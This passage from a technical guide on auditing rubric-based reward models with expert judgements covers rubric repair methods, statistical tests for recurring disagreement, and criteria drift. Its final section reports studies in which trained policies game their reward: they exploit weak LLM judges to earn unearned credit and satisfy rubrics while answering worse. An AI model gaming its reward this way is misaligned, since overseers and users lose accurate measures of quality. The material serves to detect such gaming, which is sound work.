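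It is also risky to assume that disagreement over a criterion means it is badly worded. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Opus 5.5, one of five language-model judges, rewrote the criteria on which the five disagreed most. This brought the judges closer to each other but not to people. On news summaries, it raised agreement among the judges by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while rewriting the same number of other criteria had little effect. If anything, the judges were slightly closer to human experts when the model rewrote the other criteria instead. An auditor who rewrites a criterion should therefore check whether the new marks predict experts' choices better, as well as whether the scorers now agree.

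### When the reward model disagrees with the experts

A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so any noise between repeated judgements comes from the experts. The natural benchmark for the model is therefore how often experts agree with each other. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) applies this benchmark to LLM judges that use a rubric. On one set of cases, physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time, and Claude agreed with them 82% of the time. If a reward model matched clinicians 75% of the time on that task, the overall rate alone would give the auditor little reason to suspect a serious fault.

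The comparison has to use the same task, because a judge may make different errors on another task. GPT-5, for example, was the most generous of three judges on one set of cases but scored answers 15 points below the physicians on another.

The rubric can help explain an individual conflict. On A and B it agrees with the clinicians, so the reward model is probably wrong, but on A and C it agrees with the reward model. There, the rubric and the reward model may both fail to account for layout, or the clinicians may not have noticed that the warning signs were missing. The reward model's scores for the two answers may also be so close that it barely distinguishes them.

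*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for sorting such conflicts. APTER is a training method from Ant Group that uses a shared list of 50 medical criteria written by practising physicians. Language models turn the relevant criteria into a rubric for each prompt, and an LLM judge marks each item as met or not met. The weighted total is the reward, so the rubric and the judge together serve as the reward model.

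An expert reviewing an answer first checks whether the rubric is usable for assessing it, and then whether the rubric is sound. If either check fails, the expert repairs the rubric or the shared criteria. Otherwise, the expert compares scores with the judge and confirms or overrides the judge's decision. This order matters because a judge can apply a bad rubric faithfully, and overriding its score would fix that one answer but leave the rubric's fault to affect later ones.

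Wang and colleagues illustrate the four outcomes with mathematics problems.

| Where the fault lies | Example | Judge's score | Expert's score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | It adds $8 as the 8% tax on a $60 jacket | 0 | 0 | Confirm the low score |
| The judge | It penalises a correct solution for omitting an optional step | 0.5 | 1 | Override the score and keep the rubric |
| The rubric for the prompt | It asks for examples when the problem needs a proof | 1 | 0 | Rewrite the rubric |
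| A shared criterion | It requires at least three calculation steps | 0.7 | 1 | Revise the criterion |

Experts can also change a weight, remove an irrelevant criterion or propose a missing one. Changes to the shared list take effect only after a training run ends, so that each criterion keeps its meaning while the system counts failures. An auditor could freeze the rubric during each round of an audit for the same reason.

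The procedure is sensible, but Wang and colleagues designed the four cases as illustrations and did not measure whether the adjudication improved the rubrics. The procedure also has no outcome for experts who disagree with each other, so a reviewer using it on A and C might declare the rubric flawed when half the profession would defend it.

### Finding gaps by comparing different attempts

APTER depends on an expert noticing that a rubric is faulty. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults by comparing several attempts at the same task. In the paper's example, a user asks for a column of totals in a sales spreadsheet and wants the other sheets left unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged, so both attempts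 get the same score. But only the formulas will update the totals when somebody corrects a sales figure.

They distinguish four defects:

- An unfair criterion fails attempts that do what the task asked.
- An incomplete rubric gives the same score to attempts that differ in an important way, as with the formulas and fixed numbers.
- A non-discriminating criterion gives every attempt the same verdict. It may still be worth keeping, for instance if it is a safety requirement that all the attempts happen to meet.
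- An uncheckable criterion can't be settled from the evidence, so the verdict may change when the judge repeats the check. "No other sheet is modified" is an example if it's unclear whether restyling a header counts.

First, different models, or the same model under different settings, attempt the task. A grader model marks each attempt on each criterion and cites its evidence. Another model then searches for differences between the attempts that did not affect the scores, and for the other three defects. A third model edits the rubric, and the cycle repeats until the rubric passes or the system reaches its round limit.

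Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using a benchmark's reference workbooks to decide which outputs were right. Their finished rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and source workbook alone. The first drafts, which a model wrote with access to the reference solution, performed about as well before any repair, so the gain didn't come from the repairs.

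The evidence for comparing attempts comes from a separate test with outputs from three models. Comparing these outputs led to repairs in 29 rubrics, 20 of which had passed a check based on a single attempt. On the 27 repaired tasks where the researchers could measure it, the rubrics' coverage of the benchmark's required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs based on a single attempt brought no such gain.

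The researchers then had AI agents, not human experts, audit 19 of those 20 repairs. The agents judged 11 to be improvements, 4 to be regressions and 4 to be neutral. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. On these tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of GPT-6 Astra's supposedly wrong outputs, up from 11% before the repairs. This increase is hard to interpret. Given the errors in the workbook, some of those outputs may have been right, but at least one repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. The researchers also checked the repairs on the same outputs that had prompted them. The results suggest that comparing varied attempts finds real gaps, but they don't show that the repaired rubrics would grade new work better.

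An auditor could look for gaps the same way among answers with equal checklist scores. Two fever answers might both score 3/3 but differ in whether they use bullet points and suggest aspirin. Comparing them would reveal both differences, and the clinicians' choices would show that only the aspirin matters. Neither method would find a fault that every answer shares.

### Testing whether a pattern recurs

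A difference that decides one choice may never decide another, so the auditor needs a test before adding a criterion. In the fever audit, the fitted model expects clinicians to choose A over C 40% of the time. Suppose the auditor collects ten new pairs of this kind, in which the answer with full marks buries its referral, and clinicians choose the other answer in eight of them. If the rubric were complete, the chance of eight or more such choices would be

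$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{10-k} \approx 0.012$$

A probability of 1.2% is fairly convincing for a single theme, but an auditor who reads hundreds of reasons might test 50 themes, such as buried referrals or a patronising tone. Even if the rubric had no gaps, about 0.6 of these themes would pass by chance on average, and the probability of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

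Testing each promising theme again on ten more pairs would cut the expected number of false alarms to below 0.01, but it would often miss a real pattern. If clinicians actually choose the answer with the visible referral 75% of the time, they will do so in at least eight of ten pairs only 53% of the time. With 20 pairs and a threshold of 14, the test would catch the pattern 79% of the time and produce about 0.3 false alarms across 50 themes.

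These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If two clinicians judge five pairs each, one clinician's strong dislike of long answers could create most of the pattern. When each clinician judges $m$ pairs and their judgements correlate at $\rho$, $n$ pairs provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five pairs per clinician and a correlation of 0.3, ten pairs are worth about 4.5. The auditor should spread the pairs across prompts and clinicians, and shouldn't reuse the pairs that suggested the theme.

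The 40% is also only an estimate, because it depends on the 0.4 weight for the warning signs, which a small audit may not be able to distinguish from zero. If the true weight were zero, clinicians would choose A half the time, and the chance of eight or more out of ten would rise to 5.5%.

### When to record a split

Passing the recurrence test shows that clinicians as a group favour answers with a visible referral, but not that every clinician does. Three quarters of them might choose A every time while the rest always choose C, and a new criterion would then conflict with the minority's consistent preference.

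In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics with blind and low-vision people in Britain and residents of two Indian states. For 33% of the images, participants disagreed about whether the image was appropriate. Some accepted a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape, for example, and others did not. The researchers left the most contested features out of the rubrics, which they acknowledge was a value-laden choice. This kept the rubrics short and usable, but someone who saw only the scores would not know that participants disagreed about the tape.

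An audit can instead keep the disagreement on record. This is appropriate when the experts stand by their choices on seeing the pair again, have the facts they need, agree on the checklist marks and still give opposing reasons. Establishing that kind of disagreement also takes more than two experts. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so most of the splits were one against one. Two experts from a profession divided 90 to 10 will disagree 18% of the time, compared with 50% for two from a profession divided evenly. A single split between two experts can't show how evenly their profession is divided, so the auditor should put important cases to a larger group.

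The record should give the share of experts on each side and their reasons. When 60% prefer A, no reward model can agree with more than 60% of the experts on that pair, and counting the other 40% as its errors would be misleading. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full distribution of verdicts for this reason. The auditor can also check whether the reward model's score difference is reasonable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 points. A difference of 3 points would imply that 95% of experts prefer A, when only 60% do.

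An auditor should try to resolve some disagreements. If two of five clinicians accept an answer that suggests aspirin for a feverish child, the auditor should ask whether they noticed the aspirin, because the danger is well established. The psychiatrists' disagreement about how directive a model should be is different, because a criterion that required firm instructions in every answer about self-harm would hold all three to one psychiatrist's approach.

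## Turning recurring disagreements and missed failures into rubric items

Suppose the clinicians in the fever audit keep choosing answers whose referral a parent can find quickly, and the pattern holds in new pairs. The auditor has then confirmed that the rubric is missing a criterion. Someone has to write one that other clinicians can check, test it on choices that weren't used to write it, and rescore the answers already in the audit. Researchers have automated most of this work, usually to produce better rewards for training. Human experts supplied the preferences or comments in some of these studies, but language models wrote nearly all the new rubric items.

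### Writing an item for the fever rubric

The auditor starts by collecting the pairs that show the conflict. These should include any where clinicians chose the answer with the buried referral, because an item based only on confirming cases will probably be too broad. The auditor sets aside about half the pairs, which nobody reads while drafting. The auditor then describes the difference in one sentence, staying close to the clinicians' written reasons, such as "I had to hunt for where to go."

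A first draft of the item might be "Says where to seek care within the first three sentences." Two clinicians would nearly always agree on whether an answer meets it, but it rewards advice for appearing early, and the clinicians cared about whether a parent could find and use the advice. An alternative is "Names a place to go, on a line of its own." The table applies both drafts to four invented answers.

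| Referral in the answer | Could a parent find and use it? | "Within the first three sentences" | "Names a place, on its own line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seek care as appropriate", as the opening sentence | No | Met | Not met |
| Emergency department, on its own line at the end | Yes | Not met | Met |
| Emergency department, in the middle of a long paragraph | No | Not met | Not met |
| Emergency department, as the twentieth of thirty bullet points | No | Not met | Met |

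Neither draft is right every time. The draft "A parent skimming this answer could tell where to go" is closer to what the clinicians want, but they would disagree more often about whether an answer meets it. To choose between the drafts, the auditor can edit one answer into several versions that differ only in the referral and ask clinicians to compare them.

The new item also overlaps with the existing one about where to seek care. An answer with no referral would fail both and lose two points for a single fault. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that helps avoid this. Each criterion has four parts: when it applies, what the concern is, where it stops and a neighbouring criterion begins, and examples. The first part could limit the new fever item to answers that contain a referral.

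The auditor has to refit the weights whenever the list of criteria changes, because adding the item doesn't settle the conflict by itself. If the new item is worth one point like the others, A rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and C falls from 3/3 to 3/4, so they tie. With the weights estimated earlier from the clinicians' choices, including about 1.5 for a visible referral, A scores 91% and C scores 67%.

Adding a rubric item for a dangerous failure takes less statistical evidence than adding one for a preference. If an answer with full marks suggests aspirin for a feverish child, that one case is enough. "Suggests no medicine that is unsuitable for the child's age" is a reasonable compromise between wording that is too narrow and wording that is too vague. "Does not suggest aspirin" would miss other unsafe medicines, and "suggests nothing unsafe" would leave each clinician to decide what counts as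 unsafe.

### Drawing items from contrasts

A clinician who reads only answer C might never think about layout, but reading A beside it makes the buried referral obvious. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing answers helps a language model in the same way. They trained a small policy, Qwen-2.5-7B, on general and scientific questions with human-written rubrics. Before each update, o3-mini read eight pairs of answers to each prompt. Each pair had one answer from the current policy and one from either the original model or the policy one step earlier. O3-mini turned differences that the rubric missed into weighted criteria and merged the duplicates, which left about eight new items. In a control run, it wrote items from single answers.

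| Result for the trained policy | Human rubric only | Items from single answers added | Items from pairs added (original model) | Items from pairs added (previous step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on human rubrics, new general questions | 61.0 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Win rate, new scientific questions | 51.8 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| Win rate, Arena-Hard | 52.4 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval | 46.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
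| Win rate, AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.4 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are public tests in which a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's. Rubric items drawn from pairs of answers usually led to a better policy than items drawn from single answers, but the advantage is less certain than the AlpacaEval win rates suggest. Adjusting for answer length cuts the AlpacaEval advantage from 6 or 7 points to 1 or 2. The single answers also came from the original model, so they gave o3-mini no examples of what the policy had started doing during training. Some of the gain may therefore come from using newer answers rather than from comparing answers.

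Language models judged every result in the table, and Rezaei and colleagues report no human check of the new items, though their printed examples suggest that one would have been useful. One list, printed beside a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, contains criteria about protecting neurons, which may be only a mistake in the figure. Another item for that question combines three requirements under one yes-or-no mark (a plausible route, a justification for each step, and a distinction between established and speculative reactions), so an expert could not indicate which part an answer had failed.

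They also offer a mathematical reason for adding items. Suppose the true value $U$ of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, while the rubric's score $R$ includes only some of them. Then

$$|U(y) - R(y)| = \left|\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} w_i\, m_i(y)\right| \le \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} |w_i|$$

They prove a related bound for training: the error in each policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that matters lowers the bound, assuming the criterion and its weight are right. An item that experts don't value adds a new error, which can be as large as the item's weight.

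*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence to reduce the risk of invented differences. A language model first assesses each answer on the qualities relevant to the prompt, quoting the passage that supports each remark, and then writes a short rubric from the differences. With these rubrics, a judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the preferred answer 85.8% of the time on average across three public benchmarks, compared with 79.0% with rubrics written in a single step and 76.4% with no rubrics.

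Liu and colleagues keep a rubric for training only if a language model using it picks the answer already marked as preferred. This test is weak by itself because if the model would pick the preferred answer in about three quarters of the pairs without the rubric, about three quarters of irrelevant rubrics would pass too.

A rubric can also pass by fitting one choice too closely. In their main example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company, and the losing answer is long, full of headings and cut off mid-sentence. The rubric sensibly requires a complete summary, but it also forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request. Both rules explain the choice, but the second would also penalise a complete, well-organised summary with headings. Sun and colleagues' *Support Vector Rubrics* offers some protection because it refits the weights across many pairs, so an item that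 explains one choice but contradicts many others should get little weight.

### Learning to write items from thousands of choices

Researchers can train a model on many choices to write rubrics for new prompts, instead of drafting items from one contrast at a time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes the largest attempt with highly educated human judges. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, and at least three judged each of the 5,651 pairs. They could decline pairs outside their expertise, so they were closer to specialists than crowdworkers are, though they weren't specialists in every topic.

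The rubric-writing model is given only the prompt, not the two reports, so it can't tailor an item to the faults of the report that lost. It writes a weighted list of rubric items, 13 on average, and a language model then scores both reports against that list. The rubric-writing model gets a reward of +1 if the report that most of the experts preferred scores higher, and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers also rewarded rubrics that another language model rated as well designed.

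| Rubric | Agreement with the experts' majority choice |
|---|---|
| One general rubric, written by people | 48.8% |
| Written for each prompt by GPT-5, without training | 60.8% |
| Written by Qwen3-30B, trained on design quality only | 61.5% |
| Written by Qwen3-30B, trained on experts' choices only | 64.8% |
| Written by Qwen3-30B, trained on both | 65.7% |

The test set held about 565 pairs, so each figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and the last two rows are effectively equal. Still, the results suggest that testing rubric items against experts' choices works better than asking whether the items look well designed. The general rubric did no better than chance, so a fixed list of qualities such as clarity and depth probably helps little in choosing between two good reports.

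The researchers treat the 71.4% agreement between pairs of experts as a practical upper limit, and conclude that their rubrics close most of the gap to it. The real limit could be much higher, because the labels are majority votes and a majority is more stable than one expert. Suppose each expert picks the more popular answer with probability $p$. A perfect rubric, which always picked that answer, would match the majority of three with probability

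$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.83$, two experts agree about 71% of the time, but a perfect rubric would match the majority 92% of the time. That limit falls to 71.4% only in the extreme case where experts always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The truth probably lies in between, so the rubrics may still be missing much of what the experts noticed.

The experts also wrote one to three sentences explaining each choice. The researchers used these explanations for quality control and not for training, so the model had to infer the experts' reasons from their choices.

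### Starting from experts' own words

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, collected such explanations from 411 finance professionals. The participants saw three machine-written answers to questions about companies, picked a favourite, described what they liked and suggested improvements. This produced 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 questions. The researchers call the participants "semi-expert" because they worked with business briefs but did not necessarily specialise in each question's subject.

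A language model grouped the comments into themes and compared them with an existing rubric. It kept each existing criterion or strengthened its wording, and added a new one only where the comments raised an issue the rubric didn't cover. The same steps, in the same order, would suit an audit.

The main results were five broad qualities: depth, clarity and brevity, organisation, summaries and tables, and citations. These are not yet specific enough to check. What participants considered brief depended on the question, so no word limit would capture it. About a third of the suggested improvements were blank or no longer than five words. The language model also identified expectations that participants had not always stated, such as comparisons with rival companies. Ling and colleagues found this useful for product design, but an auditor should label such items as the model's suggestions until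 an expert endorses them.

The study's validation tested rewritten answers, not the rubric. A language model revised each of 50 favourite answers twice, once using the written critiques and once using only the votes. A hundred other professionals rated the originals at 6.87 out of 10 on average, the critique-based versions at 7.33 and the vote-based versions at 7.29. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. Critiques may still be worth collecting for an audit, which is meant to explain choices as well as improve answers.

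Answers originally rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average after rewriting. Some of that drop is expected, because answers with unusually high ratings tend to score lower the next time. Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to unnecessary restructuring. If they are right, a preference for tables or summaries should not become a rubric item that applies to every answer.

Margin comments are more specific because each belongs to a particular passage. Yoshida and colleagues had a language model infer a rubric from such comments and use it to predict what a reviewer would write about other marked passages. When a prediction was wrong, the model received the real comment along with the criteria it had relied on, and revised the rubric. After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version of the rubric that best predicted comments in a separate validation set.

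They scored the predicted comments from 0 to 10 by how closely they matched the real ones. Across nine tasks, the average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the revised version. The rubrics made less difference on the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, where the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The proposal comments all came from one reviewer, so that rubric may describe one person's habits as much as any shared standard.

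In six professional fields, the researchers could compare the learned rubrics with reference rubrics. From first draft to revision, coverage of the reference criteria rose in five of the fields, and the average gain across all six was 1.17 points out of 10. Much of that gain came from health, where coverage rose by 3.80, compared with an average of 0.64 in the other five fields. Precision, which falls when a rubric contains excessive or inappropriate criteria, dropped by 0.19 on average. A language model generated the comments in these fields from the reference rubrics, and a language model also graded the match. The method can therefore recover criteria that somebody has already written down, which is easier than discovering criteria that experts have never put into words.

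### Testing items and removing them

A criterion needs to earn its place on pairs that nobody used to write it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, define three measures for this:

- Coverage is the share of pairs in which the item favours one answer over the other.
- Precision is the share of those pairs in which it favours the preferred answer.
- Contribution is the drop in the whole rubric's accuracy when the item is removed.

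Suppose the new fever item separates the answers in 60 of 200 reserved pairs, and clinicians chose the answer that meets it in 45 of them. Its coverage is 30% and its precision is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. If the rubric agrees with the clinicians on 148 pairs with the item and 139 without it, the item's contribution is 4.5 percentage points. Two near-duplicate items can each have a contribution of zero, because when one is removed the other still separates the same pairs, so the auditor should remove one item at a time and recalculate the contributions after each removal.

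Xie and colleagues also remove overlap automatically. They draft criteria for individual pairs, revise any that fail to pick the preferred answer, and then select the criteria that differ most in meaning as a set. Seventy pairs produced about 60 criteria, grouped under five headings. With these, Qwen3-8B reached 80.9% on RewardBench2, a public test of reward models, versus 78.2% for a conventional reward model trained on 26 million pairs. However, the most diverse criteria are not necessarily the most important, since two differently worded items about dosing might both matter more than an unusual one about tone.

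Rubrics probably contain many unnecessary items. When Liu and colleagues randomly deleted criteria from an existing training set and retrained a reward model, its accuracy stayed within about 0.4 points of the original 95.65%. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. Accuracy would also have changed little if the reward model could identify the better answer without using the rubric much.

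The clearest evidence for pruning comes from *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). Its system uses GPT-5.1 to draft five rubrics for a prompt, selects one, adds items in four steps and then removes some. The researchers had a language model score answers from eight other models, once with the generated rubric and once with one written by human experts. They measured how closely the two rankings matched on four benchmarks.

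| Stage | Average number of items | Rank correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Items from the unused drafts added | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Missing requirements from the prompt added | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Faults found in deliberately bad answers added | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Omissions found in answers that pass every item added | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Misleading items removed | 26.7 | 0.408 |

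The first two steps added four items but produced no measurable improvement. Most of the gain from adding items came from the next step, in which a model wrote bad answers that the rubric might overlook and a reviewer who couldn't see the rubric listed their faults. Clinicians could do the same by writing the worst answer they can that still scores 3/3. Removing about four items raised the correlation further, and a second round of adding and removing items brought it to 0.428. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, and each average is uncertain by roughly 0.02, but the differences are somewhat more reliable than that suggests because the stages were compared on the same prompts.

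Tkachenko and colleagues remove an item if a weak or evasive answer could satisfy it, or if it favours the wrong model. For the second check they compute

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of a stronger model's answers} - \text{pass rate of a weaker model's answers}$$

and delete items for which $e(c)$ is below −0.10. This assumes that the stronger model's answers are better in the respect that the item measures. In the fever audit, a strong model might write long answers that bury the referral, while a weak model writes three sentences and puts it on view. The rule would then delete the very item the clinicians wanted. An auditor can replace the two models with the answers that experts chose and rejected.

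Pruning should also keep safety items that every current answer meets, because a later version of the policy might fail them. Hasanbeig and colleagues' *RubricCraft* does this.

Unneeded items also reduce the weight of the important ones. A response with a wrong dose loses a third of the points under the three-item fever rubric, but would lose about 8% under a rubric with 13 equally weighted items.

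### Approving, freezing and rescoring

An expert who didn't propose an item should mark a few answers with it before approving it. This clinician needs to judge separately whether the wording is clear enough to apply and whether the quality deserves points at all. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise recommend that experts always review the rubrics their system generates.

An expert's standards can still change after they approve a rubric. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a tool to grade language-model outputs and build automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. They added some after seeing new kinds of failure and reinterpreted others, which the researchers called criteria drift. These were software practitioners, not specialists auditing a reward model, but clinicians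 who read a hundred fever answers could easily change their minds about what counts as a visible referral.

Drift is a good reason to try a rubric out before freezing it, and to freeze it before taking the measurements that the audit will report. The clinicians could revise the rubric freely during a pilot, then apply one numbered version throughout the main round. They would log any changes proposed during that round for the next one, as in *APTER*. Having them regrade some early answers, unannounced, near the end would show whether they had become stricter under the same wording.

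When a new version takes effect, the auditor should rescore the earlier answers. Under the expanded fever rubric with equal weights, C drops from 100% to 75% even though the answer is unchanged. A chart that mixed scores from the two versions would show a false decline in quality. If rescoring everything is impractical, the auditor can score a random sample under both versions to estimate how much the new rubric changes the results. The auditor should also keep the old scores, because they show which conclusions depended on the missing item.

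### Whether the loop closes coverage gaps

The useful test of whether a revised rubric has closed a gap is whether it predicts the choices of experts who had no part in writing it, on new prompts. Adding items that explain more of the past choices is not enough, because a language model with enough candidate items can find one that fits almost any set of choices, including those that experts made carelessly. The deep-research study comes closest to this test because it used human choices on prompts held out from training, but language models wrote and applied the rubrics. None of the studies in this section had experts use an updated rubric to mark new answers.

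The two coverage measures used by Yoshida et al. and Tkachenko et al. are also limited because they compare new rubrics with existing ones. If the experts who wrote the reference rubric forgot about layout, an item on layout would look useless or excessive. These comparisons can show that a system recovers known criteria, but finding unknown ones in an audit requires fresh judgements of whole answers.

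Rubrics learned from one kind of work may not suit another. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubric-writing model from the deep-research study on their own benchmarks, giving it only the prompts. Its correlation with expert rubrics ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, and on the difficult pairs in *RubricBench* it agreed with people 52.9% of the time when its scores clearly favoured one answer. The comparison is uneven because the model was smaller than the one behind *Rubricon* and its designers had trained it for research reports. Still, the results suggest that an item confirmed on fever answers needs another test before it goes into a rubric for a different task, such as medication reviews.

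The loop can also turn a bias into a rubric item. If clinicians unknowingly favour longer answers, a model looking for differences might propose "explains the topic in depth". Held-out testing wouldn't catch the problem, because the same bias would shape the clinicians' choices on new pairs and the item would predict them. Annotators in the deep-research study received explicit warnings about length, formatting and the number of citations, but the researchers did not report whether the warnings worked. But experts don't always reward length. In Ling and colleagues' pilot, the wordiest of the three models averaged 696 words and the briefest 315, yet across both rounds of the study the briefest won 37% of the overall votes and the wordiest 27%.

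Comparing answers of equal length also helps. If a suspicious item's precision falls from 75% to about 50% on these comparisons, the item was probably a proxy for length. If its precision holds up, the clinicians can still decide that the quality shouldn't count, because accurate predictions show that experts respond to a quality, not that a reward model should.

The auditor could afford to test the loop directly. New clinicians would choose between answers without seeing either rubric, and the auditor would compare how often the old and new versions scored the chosen answer higher. Suppose only the new version agrees with the clinician on 12% of pairs, and only the old one does on 5%. Detecting that 7-point improvement with 80% probability would take about 270 pairs. The auditor could also delete a sound criterion, such as the one about where to seek care, and run the loop with clinicians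 who had never seen it. If they didn't restore it, the auditor would have little reason to expect the loop to find unknown gaps.

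## Whether two formats make gaming easier to detect

A rubric that predicts experts' choices well on today's answers may stop doing so once developers train a policy against it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the answers are no better. Answers can score higher because they mislead the judge who applies the rubric, or because they satisfy the rubric while losing some quality it doesn't cover.

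Suppose a policy trained on the fever rubric starts writing, "Care is available if you become concerned." If the judge awards the point for saying where to seek care, the policy is exploiting the judge's mistake. The criterion is sound, and a more careful judge would withhold the point. Answer C, however, deserves full marks under the rubric, so a better judge would give it the same score, even though a parent might miss the referral. To catch a policy that has learned to write like C, someone has to compare the answers without the rubric.

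A hybrid audit can look for both problems by taking answers to the same prompts from before and after training.

| Reward model's score | Experts' checklist marks | Experts' rubric-free choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No better | Old answer | The policy has fooled the reward model |
| Rises | Better | Old answer | The policy satisfies the rubric but has lost a quality outside it |
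| Rises | No better | New answer | The rubric lacks something that matters, or length and style have swayed the experts |
| Rises | Better | New answer | The answers have improved, or both formats share a bias |

The studies closest to this comparison used language models in place of the experts. They used a rubric applied by an LLM judge as the reward, not a reward model that outputs a single score. They show how gaming develops and what exposes it, but not how often clinicians would notice it.

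### Fooling the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, with a rubric for each prompt. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, applied them in others. A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

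Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, and measured how much of that credit the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, N_i\, J_i}{\sum_i w_i\, N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits criterion $i$, and $J_i$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the answer as failing it. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly gained credit was unearned. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 and then fell to 27.7, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Under the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

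A stronger judge therefore helps a great deal, but it is hard to say how much gaming remains. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members when compared with human experts' marks on a separate set of answers, so some of the remaining 15 to 28% may be the panel's mistakes.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferring something the answer never stated, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Auditors can reduce the partial-credit errors by giving each criterion a single requirement. They can also check new credits first, since those show which recent changes in the policy's answers raised its score.

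Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything relevant to that criterion while keeping the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only general remarks were deleted, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so deleting the required content lowered the rates by only 11 and 25 points more. In one example, the criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived, but the judge gave credit for a remark that guidelines differ between regions.

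The deletion test would also work on a reward model that has no criteria. An auditor could delete the sentence in answer A that says where to seek care, have a clinician confirm that no referral remains, and score the answer again. If the score barely changes, the reward model gives the referral little weight. A drop in the score might only reflect the shorter answer, so the auditor should also delete an unimportant sentence of similar length from another copy for comparison.

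### Satisfying the rubric while answering worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the policy trained with the strong judge had actually improved. The three panel models compared its answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

The table counts the prompts on which a majority of the panel picked a winner both ways.

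| | Original preferred without the rubric | Trained model preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferred with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained model preferred with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

The rubric verdict barely predicted the rubric-free one. The original model won the rubric-free comparison in 86% of the pairs where the rubric favoured it, and in 82% of the pairs where the rubric favoured the trained model. An audit that used only the rubric would have shown a large improvement.

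The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. In comparisons made without the rubric, the original won 74% of the pairs where the rubric favoured it, but only 49% of the pairs where the rubric favoured the trained model. This may be because physicians write better rubrics. But the policy had also never trained on these, and a rubric is probably more informative before a policy has learned to satisfy it.

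On a seven-point scale, the trained model's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

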